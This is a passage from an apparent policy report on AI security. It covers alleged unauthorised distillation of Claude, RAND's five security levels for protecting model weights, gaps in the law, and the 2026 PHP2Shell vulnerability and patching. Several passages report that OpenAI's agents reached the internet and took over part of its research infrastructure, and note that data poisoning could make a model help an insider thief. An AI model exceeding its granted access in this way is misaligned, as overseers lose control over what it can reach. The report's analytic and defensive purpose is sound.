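However, NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*, citing The Information, reports that China has opened investigations into both companies over the customer data that allegedly went to Claude. This suggests that the authorities take at least this part of Anthropic's report seriously, though an investigation isn't a finding of guilt.

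Anthropic's evidence is strongest on the number of exchanges, because the requests arrived on its own servers. It is harder to show who sent them, because different companies use the same middlemen, and some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It is even harder to prove how the answers were used, because the training took place on other companies' computers. Anthropic saw some of this training because some of the developers used Claude to write the software for their training runs, and SenseTime had Claude monitor its runs.

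Anthropic also has something to gain from the accusations. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheaper rivals threaten its business. In a June letter to two US senators, it asked Congress for tighter limits on chip exports and for penalties on developers who distil without permission. These interests don't make the accusations false, but they are a reason for an independent investigator to examine the logs.

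### Is it theft?

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has attributed part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation", according to the online law and policy journal Just Security.

Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's label of theft "somewhat loaded". American developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of text and images from the internet, often without asking the creators, so it is awkward for them to argue that learning from someone else's output is theft only when the output is theirs.

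Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, says in the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) that the whole industry uses distillation. He accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" so that others can't follow. He is right that the technique is common, but Anthropic objects to the lack of permission and the fraud, and developers don't need fake identities or stolen cards to distil their own models.

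The word "theft" fits some ways of copying a model better than others. Using a stolen API key is theft by any ordinary standard, since the key's owner pays for every request. A company that opens an account under a false name and pays its bills has committed fraud and broken the terms of service, but the maker still has its model and has been paid. The maker loses money later if customers leave for a cheaper imitation. Buying saved conversations from a middleman resembles theft even less, and the people with the best reason to complain may be the users whose conversations were sold.

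Whether unauthorised copying is called theft or a breach of contract affects what governments can do about it. A breach of contract usually goes to a civil court, which has little power over a company in another country, while theft and fraud can lead to criminal charges and sanctions. Just Security wants the US government to use its existing legal powers in stages of increasing severity. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plans would frighten China's AI developers. Anthropic's figures support his view so far, since the heaviest traffic it has reported came after the White House memo.

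## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer can't disable a stolen copy of its model, so it has to stop thieves before they get the weights. How much security that takes depends on the thief, because measures that defeat a lone criminal may do little against a spy agency with a thousand specialists.

### Five security levels

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it.

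| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | A second login check, a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, physical security keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal groups and insiders | Few central copies, approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
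| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, parts only from extremely reliable suppliers |

RAND defines a system at any of the first four levels as one that can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to withstand. It defines the top level, SL5, more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

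The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is one in 100, through four one in 10,000, and through eight one in 100 million. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's password opens all eight, the chance of getting through them all is still one in ten.

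RAND offered its lists as guidance, not as a certification standard. Saying that a company is "at SL3" is a judgement about dozens of separate measures, and experts could disagree about it.

### What the measures stop and what they cost

A thief needs only the least protected copy of a model, so a developer at SL3 keeps the weights on a few closely monitored systems. Researchers then can't copy a model to any available machine. Long training runs make it harder to limit copies because they regularly save their progress as checkpoints in case something breaks, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that existing security standards don't cover checkpoints well enough.

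Most employees need to use a model but don't need a copy of its weights. A developer can give them software that lets them query the model or train it further but not copy the weights. This stops both dishonest employees and intruders using an employee's password, but it hinders researchers whose experiments the software doesn't support.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should still have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND thinks better software would make the choice easier, since people could do more of their work without direct access.

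If sensitive actions need two people's approval, a thief can't succeed by bribing one employee or stealing one login. Two employees could still conspire, but a developer can make that harder by rotating who approves what. Staff lose time waiting for a colleague's approval, which matters most in an emergency at night.

A hardware limit on outgoing data can increase the time needed to copy a large model from hours to years. The experts argued heatedly about this measure, with some calling it extremely useful with almost no side effects and others saying it would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. They may have had different systems in mind, since a model that answers millions of customers sends out much more data than one that a few researchers use.

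Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored or sent over a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. With confidential computing, it decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use.

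An isolated network has no connection to the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the program that supplied them with software packages. An isolated network would not have given them that route, but engineers would have had to check every package and carry it in. RAND's version of SL5 puts security ahead of keeping the service running. For example, if an isolated system broke down, engineers could not plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

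Vetting can keep out a spy who applies for a job, and continued monitoring may catch an employee who has been bribed or threatened. Both slow down hiring, and some good researchers will refuse to work under them.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

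### New designs for stopping states

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The group thanks contributors including the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, though not all of them necessarily endorse the draft.

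The draft describes a network that has no outside connections but may link several sites. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and digitally signed. Hardware limits the speed of its link to the rest of the network, and anyone who needs to move more data than this allows has to carry it on encrypted drives.

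Nobody can write and run code interactively inside an enclave, which would frustrate researchers who like to try things out, so the draft lets them experiment in the larger network outside the enclaves. AI models can also run experiments there, in confined environments. A company could save capacity on the slow link by deleting a model's written reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the answer.

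The speed limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data the model has to send out, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. If developers learn to make very capable models much smaller, this defence will weaken.

The rooms that house the network have no windows or wireless devices, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out. People enter through double doors that admit one person at a time, and at least two approved people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

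RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) has a narrower aim, which is to design data centers that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. For the most important components, engineers would prove mathematically that the design does what it should.

RAND says that companies could build these sites today with proven technology. The sites would have fixed software, few connections and very restricted physical access. A company that trains new models and updates them for customers couldn't work that way, so RAND's claim is consistent with its 2024 finding that SL5 was out of reach. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

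The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, to find threats that the guidance misses. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft recommends checking every user and device continuously, using confidential computing, and requiring a person to approve critical steps such as deploying a model.

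The NIST draft covers only the computers. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project, so a company that followed all of their advice could still unknowingly hire a spy. Following the draft is also voluntary, but Wiley Rein's lawyers point out that earlier NIST guidance has ended up in government contracts. Parts of this draft could eventually become binding in the same way on companies that sell to the US government.

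### Problems without a solution yet

Today's AI chips can't protect themselves as well as SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues want a chip that keeps the weights secret even from the computer it sits in. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of this protection depends on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who compromises the processor may be able to bypass it. Makers of commercial chips also don't promise protection against physical attacks. A company can guard the building to prevent such attacks, but a guard could be working for the thief.

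Even if a chip runs only approved operations, an attacker might combine several harmless ones in an order that leaks the weights. Researchers have proposed designing chips to check the order of operations, or having a company approve larger blocks of code as a whole. Neither idea is ready for all of a developer's work. New chip features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its supplier well before then.

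Developers that train one model at several sites normally have to send large amounts of data between the sites throughout the training run. But the draft standard doesn't allow a direct network connection between two enclaves, because its drafters aren't sure that even two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, would keep out a leading state. Couriers could carry drives between the sites once a day, but nobody knows whether a company could train a frontier model that way. If not, the company would need to fit the whole training run into one building with enough electricity to power it.

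Private companies also can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with interviews and close monitoring for the most sensitive. It doesn't settle whether these measures are enough without government help, how to screen foreign employees equally well, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of states such as California and Illinois allow. It also lets a company's own security chief certify the company's buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any real assurance.

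Finally, even a developer that isolates its network has to bring in training data, some of which may be hostile. An attacker could plant text on the internet that makes a model misbehave after training on it, and that model might then help a thief from inside the network. The draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but says that even the best screening available can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

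### What companies promise and what they have

Anthropic has published the most detail about which attackers it tries to stop. In May 2025, it adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. It described these measures, which included controls on outgoing data, as protection against non-state attackers. The standard as originally written covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, along with state hacking without a specific target. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, as well as about ten private groups with similar resources.

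Until shortly before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. It then extended the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and to sophisticated insiders generally. This was a considerable gap, because insiders were one of the few risks RAND's experts had agreed about.

Anthropic later reversed course. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the third version of the company's safety policy requires protection against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against every insider, including the chief executive, and names the security level SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, puts its recommendations for the industry in a separate section. These recommendations bind the company less than promises would.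 Anthropic explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one company would find some safeguards difficult to achieve alone.

Google has aimed lower, and OpenAI has said less about its security. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, complained in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't designed to stop criminal groups or insiders. Google may have raised its target since. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI told a newspaper in December 2026 that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. That answer doesn't name any attacker that OpenAI expects to stop.

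The Financial Times reported on December 4 that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the report cited two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, also said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

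These are estimates, and the news reports don't list which measures the companies lack. But the estimates fit with what the companies have disclosed. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use advanced techniques, and added that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level.

OpenAI's experience in July also supports a rating below SL3. Its own agents started with limited access inside the company, much as a junior employee would, and took over part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI has not reported losing any weights, and it may protect them better than the systems the agents reached, but stopping insiders is one of the main purposes of SL3. Outsiders' unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April is weaker evidence, because they had access to an account and not to the weights.

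If the estimates are right, criminals would probably struggle to steal the weights of the best models, but a determined state might well succeed. AI companies could have protected their weights better by now. In 2024, RAND listed seven priority measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and using confidential computing. It said that none was widely used and that companies could introduce all of them within a year.

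RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) gives companies a more detailed list, with 262 measures against 31 of the most feasible kinds of attack. RAND thinks a company could put them all in place, and so reach SL3, within six to 12 months. However, SL3 doesn't cover attacks by state agencies.

### What the law requires

Three laws require developers of the most powerful models to address security, but none sets a level like RAND's.

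Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that includes most frontier models. Their makers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act doesn't define "adequate", and it defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death or damage to property, so a theft of weights that hasn't led to such harm may not qualify.

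A voluntary code of practice signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google requires signatories to choose a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for states, which is close to SL3. They must also report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from being changed or taken by insiders or outsiders, but the developer decides how strong that protection should be. A company that published a plan for SL2 and carried it out would meet this requirement.

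Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied a model, the company might have no duty under this provision to report the theft until someone was hurt, which could be a year later.

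New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought much of it into line with California's law, so the final act may leave a gap similar to California's.

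Models that a company uses only internally are another gap, because the EU's duties apply to models placed on the European market. A developer that keeps a model for its own research in the United States can argue that Article 55 doesn't apply, even if the model is its most dangerous. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

California's law does cover such models. It requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their safety frameworks and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. This gives officials some warning that a dangerous model exists but doesn't let them require stronger security for it.

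RAND has studied how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. It found that a working system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to check compliance and punish violations. The AI laws are weakest on requirements and compliance checks. A regulator can fine a company for breaking its published promises, but first has to find out what happens inside the company's data centres.

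### Is SL5 attainable in time?

Participants in this debate disagree about whether the leading companies should pay now for SL5, which they might need in 2028. Nobody in the debate thinks the companies could switch to it next month.

Opponents of stronger security can object that it could slow companies down. Rosen, who favours it, says that companies would have to isolate systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, which could slow research. A company that did this alone could fall behind rivals that didn't, a problem Nevo calls a "race to the bottom". The risk of falling behind is a reason to make every company follow the same rules, but without such rules it also gives each company a good reason to wait.

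SL5 also conflicts with how AI companies earn money. The draft standard's network has no public access, so a company can't use it to sell access to a model over the internet. If the same model also runs on ordinary servers for customers, a thief can attack those servers instead. Isolation therefore makes most sense for models that a company hasn't released.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers, and open-weight models may catch up with a stolen one within months. If a model's lead lasts only six months, a building that takes three years to finish can protect it during that time only if planning began before the model existed. Supporters of SL5, however, see this delay as a reason for companies to start now.

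Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that better security is urgent because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve in months. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that, on the current path, Security Level 5 (SL5) will arrive after AI has begun to automate AI research. A stolen model would then be worth far more, because the thief could use it to develop better ones.

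The task force wants companies to prepare for SL5 now, without working under it yet, so that they could switch within six months of deciding to. A company can add shielding and separate rooms much more cheaply while it is building a data centre than later, when it would have to tear out walls. If it never needs SL5, it loses the money it spent on preparation but hasn't slowed its researchers for years by working under it.

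This argument is persuasive for buildings and chips, but a six-month switch requires the company to recognise the need half a year before a theft. A state that wants the weights may also have infiltrated the company already. RAND found that sophisticated intruders usually stay hidden for years. A company that isolates its network in 2028 might still employ a spy who joined in 2026, or use equipment that somebody tampered with on its way from the factory.

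A task force could also meet its target of 2028 or 2029 and still be too late, if AI companies' forecasts are right. OpenAI has said it expects automated AI researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2026 that AI might build its own successor without human help within one or two years. These companies have a financial interest in such forecasts, but if they cite them to investors, they should also take them into account when planning their security.

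A developer could start by building one isolated site for its strongest unreleased model, along the lines of RAND's August design. This looks more realistic than moving the whole company to SL5, and it would let the developer measure some of the productivity lost to the restrictions instead of guessing. It would not protect the model during training, when its weights are on many more machines.

Governments will probably have to help companies protect model weights. They know more about foreign spies, can vet people more thoroughly and have encryption equipment that they don't normally let private companies use. Anthropic told the Financial Times that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security and required cooperation with government, ProtoThema reports. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says that more investment is needed but puts more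 of the responsibility on the companies. She thinks they could do far more than they do now and "should frankly be required to", according to Free Press Journal.

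## Whether flaws can be fixed before attackers use them

The head start that defenders get from restricted models is useful only if they can fix their software in time.

The exposure window runs from when attackers have a working exploit until the computer's owner installs the fix. If attackers get an exploit on 1 March and a dentist's office installs the fix on 10 March, the office is exposed for nine days. An office that installed the fix in February was never exposed, and one that never installs it stays exposed for as long as the computer runs.

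### Where the time goes

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a fix, release it and install it. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. An example is PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password.

The PHP project had a chance to fix one of them two years earlier. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a developer noticed signs of the problem in 2024 while working through the results of a security audit. Nobody knew how an attacker could use it, so the team prioritized clearer problems. Each proposed fix also had a drawback, such as breaking existing software, and the team couldn't settle on one. The PHP Foundation, which funds and coordinates work on the language, later called the delay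 a structural failure. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026).

On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began a new audit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Step | Dates in 2026 | What AI did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | 30 July to 11 August | Helped turn the old problem into a working exploit | Decided where to look |
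| Confirming | From 11 August | Helped check reports and reproduce exploits | Judged the reports, and sorted out over 100 others that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce |
| Writing the fix | August to October | Helped researchers find further ways to attack | Chose a fix that existing websites could live with |
| Releasing | Planned for 22 October, moved to 21 October | Little | Agreed on a date and gave suppliers the fix in advance |
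| Installing | From 21 October | Helped some companies work out which updates they needed | Updated the servers, often after testing |

Calif had an exploit 12 days after starting the audit, and the fix came out 71 days later. If AI had cut those 12 days to one, the fix would have arrived only 11 days sooner. OpenAI says the repair took so long because it required major changes to PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

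The same article raises the possibility that the flaws would have stayed harmless if nobody had used AI to exploit them. But OpenAI's own researchers reported the same cause on the same day as Calif, and on 24 August the Google-owned security company Wiz reported another way to attack. Wiz's discovery is better evidence that others would have found the problem, because Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme. A criminal group with a similar model could probably have found it too.

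### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A fix changes a program's code, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see roughly where the flaw was, but then has to write an exploit. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that it used to take a month or two for someone to demonstrate an exploit, and another month or two for it to reach criminals' toolkits. He says it now takes hours or days. Releasing a fix therefore protects the people who install it at once, but can put everyone else in more danger.

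That is why developers often give suppliers a fix in advance, so that each can prepare its own version. But every organisation that knows about the flaw might leak it. If 100 organisations each have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI proposed after the PHP case for deciding whom to tell about a flaw. The criteria are how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. The affected project's maintainers make the final decision. OpenAI has not settled how long a flaw should stay secret, and is asking maintainers and researchers for advice.

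### The October emergency

The PHP team planned to publish its fixes on 22 October. On 17 October, somebody tried to use the flaws against one of Amazon's decoy servers. DT Next's *What Is PHP?* reports that Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned the details of the flaws, but the attempt suggests that those details had leaked from the group preparing the fixes.

The secret became public on the afternoon of 20 October, when the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online. One person who posted the numbers, a self-employed consultant, later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The PHP team moved the release forward by a day. About half an hour after the team announced this, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread even after Calif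 deleted it.

The next morning, Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, published repaired software more than six hours early. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation criticised the company for letting attackers study the fix before most users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision, saying he had consulted other researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not just customers.

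PHP released the emergency fixes on 21 October. Britain's NCSC urged organisations to consider taking offline anything they couldn't repair immediately. In the UK, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution, and the BBC took down parts of its website. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among those that also went offline. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

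The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and soon millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Such counts are weak evidence of harm. The hosting company Webglobe received thousands of requests related to the flaws, but its technology chief says in a sponsored Lupa.cz article, *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, that they were mainly scans by tools that check whether a server is vulnerable. He says it would have been untrue to claim that the company had repelled thousands of attacks.

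By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers succeeded 35 times against decoys that a researcher had made easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks had also withdrawn its claim that an attack on a European government agency involved the flaws.

### Later break-ins

On the same day, the security company Dream reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell and a Linux flaw to take over 24 Palo Alto firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* adds that Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

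From 30 October, other attackers broke into Check Point security gateways, mainly at Israeli organisations, and erased data on servers behind them. Check Point had released a fix about a week earlier, according to Network Security Magazine's *Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Check Point Gateways to Deploy TSGA Backdoor* (2026). These victims therefore had the chance to install the fix before the attack.

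About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought people had overstated the threat. Other break-ins may still be undiscovered. A server's memory can hold other users' passwords and API keys, and Wiz showed that one form of the attack could read them without running any code, so it might leave nothing for an investigator to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an opinion article, points out that a fix does nothing about credentials attackers have already taken, which could include keys for AI services.

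The attacks stayed small partly because an exploit that works on one server often fails on another, depending on how each server's owner has built and configured PHP. The security company Kaspersky found that attackers had chosen only 240 targets out of about 19,000 devices, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026).

In a test by the security company Hacktron, frontier models adapted an exploit to a new server in hours, while the open-weight models it tried failed. If that result is right, restrictions on frontier models gave some protection to unpatched servers. That protection will weaken as open-weight models improve.

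### Who installed the fix

IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* measured how quickly websites updated to a fixed version of PHP. IPinfo, which collects data about internet addresses, tracked 87,865 sites that ran supported versions and had not shown the fix by 22 October. It separately tracked 265,141 sites on older versions.

| Websites | Who has to act | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
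| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP | The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| On cloud servers from four providers | The server's owner | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| On PHP versions 5.4 to 8.1 | Usually the server's owner | Not reported | 2.8% |

Site owners in the first group didn't have to do anything. In the second group, two-thirds of the sites that hadn't changed were already at least four releases behind when the emergency began. Sites in the third group had no ordinary update to install. For some of these older versions, PHP's developers provided a repair that an expert could build into the software, but most owners needed to move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting parts of the website.

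All three figures are minimums, because some suppliers repair PHP without changing the version number that a scan can see. The scan could have missed many such repairs in the third group. IPinfo thinks missed repairs can explain little of the gap between the first two groups, because it excluded versions that Linux suppliers had labelled as their own, and several major suppliers did change the number.

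Censys, a company that scans the internet, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that after nearly a week, 11.2 million PHP services were running a patched version and 32.5 million were still vulnerable. Another 60 million didn't reveal their version. Updates surged for two days and then fell sharply. On 19 November, Censys still counted more than half of about 50 million exposed servers as unpatched.

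The number of vulnerable machines Wiz could see fell by about 67 per cent in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one, which may be all an attacker needs.

Owners also have good reason to hesitate, because a fix can break a working system. The US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network in November. Suppose a fix has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage that would cost a company $1 million. The expected cost of installing it untested is $10,000. If waiting a week for tests carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a $50 million attack, the expected cost of waiting is $50,000, so the company should install the fix now. With a less dangerous flaw, testing first could be better.

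### More flaws to fix

The PHP team handled one emergency while the number of known vulnerabilities was growing quickly. TheBlaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to* (2026) quotes the researcher Jerry Gamblin, who counted 100,000 vulnerabilities published between 1 January and 18 November 2026. The first 100,000 ever published had taken eighteen and a half years. IPinfo puts the 2025 average at about 4,000 a month, or about 48,000 for the year, so the 2026 count was already more than double the previous year's total. In October and November, the rate was over 17,000 a month.

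The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. At that rate, about 670 of 48,000 flaws would be exploited, and 1,400 of 100,000, so defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws. Daniel gives a higher historical rate of 5 or 6 per cent, perhaps because he counts exploitation differently, but the number of exploited flaws still doubles if the rate holds.

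Twice as many exploited flaws may not mean twice as many victims, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. The share of published flaws that are exploited could still rise, since attackers have had little time to use those published in the autumn.

Large software makers have produced many more fixes. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to the news site Krebs on Security. Microsoft usually combines its fixes into larger updates, so customers don't have to install each one separately.

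Smaller projects have more trouble keeping up. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. The ledger understates what AI has helped to repair, since it lists fewer fixes than the 271 Mozilla made in Firefox alone. Still, maintainers have thousands of reports to deal with, and attackers with similar models could find some of the same flaws in the meantime.

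### Who gains from faster discovery

Optimists think defenders will gain because they can test their own code before anyone else sees it. In the Bloomberg Opinion column *PHP vulnerabilities*, Lee calls the PHP case the "most significant victory for the good guys so far" in AI cybersecurity. Before any known attack succeeded, researchers had found the flaws and the PHP team had a fix nearly ready.

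Optimists also argue that the supply of flaws is finite. Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy expects more old flaws to surface but says "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Daniel compares the present to a forest fire that clears old growth, and hopes developers will use AI to remove flaws from new software before releasing it.

Whether the supply of flaws runs out depends on how fast developers add new ones. If a program has 300 serious flaws, and its developers fix 80 a year and add 20, they will all be gone in five years. If the developers add 80 a year, the number will never fall. In November, PHP released fixes for 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). These affected only servers with unusual configurations, which might mean that the most easily exploited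 flaws are running out, but one month of results can't establish that.

The security engineer Eric Rescorla is more pessimistic. In his July 2026 working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, he acknowledges some progress in using AI to secure software but judges that attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

The PHP case supports the optimists' view of finding flaws and writing fixes, but it supports Rescorla's view of what happens after a fix is released. About three-quarters of the servers whose version Censys could see were still vulnerable after nearly a week, so fast patching can't be the main reason no mass attack followed. The difficulty of adapting the exploit probably mattered more, and the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

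The optimistic view fits software that its maker or a hosting company updates for everyone. Mozilla can find a flaw in Firefox and send the fix to its users. GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, fixed its online service before announcing a critical flaw in October, but customers who ran GitLab on their own machines had to install the fix themselves.

Rescorla's view fits those self-run machines, especially devices whose owners don't realise what software is inside them. The Palo Alto firewalls contained PHP, although few people would think of a firewall as a web server. On 28 October, the Dutch cybersecurity agency was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws, of which it had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the forensics expert Hal Pomeranz expects owners will never repair many such devices.

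Home servers have a similar problem. A fix for four flaws in Plex, a program for storing and streaming films, came out in early August. Attacks began on 17 October, a day after someone published a description of the flaws. They still infected machines because some owners had not installed the fix, which had been available for more than two months.

IPinfo's other measurements suggest that owners act after a specific warning or a real attack. When Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certain security certificates, the share of US university addresses that used them fell from 88 to 9 per cent within a week. After attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, owners took about 90 per cent of the exposed control pages offline within a month but didn't repair the systems.

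OpenAI has suggested continuously scanning the whole internet for flaws and either alerting owners or repairing their systems automatically. Automatic repair could reach the forgotten servers that account for much of the problem. But whoever made the repairs would need the legal right to change other people's computers, and a faulty repair could break thousands of them at once.

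## Does stolen access lead to serious harm?

Criminals have used stolen AI keys to break into companies and expose people's political opinions, but they did it with models that anyone could pay to use. A thief who got hold of a restricted model such as Mythos might do much more damage. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. For a time, restricted models can do damage that freely available models cannot.
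2. Attackers can get access to restricted models within that time.
3. Access is what attackers lack, so they can turn it into harm.
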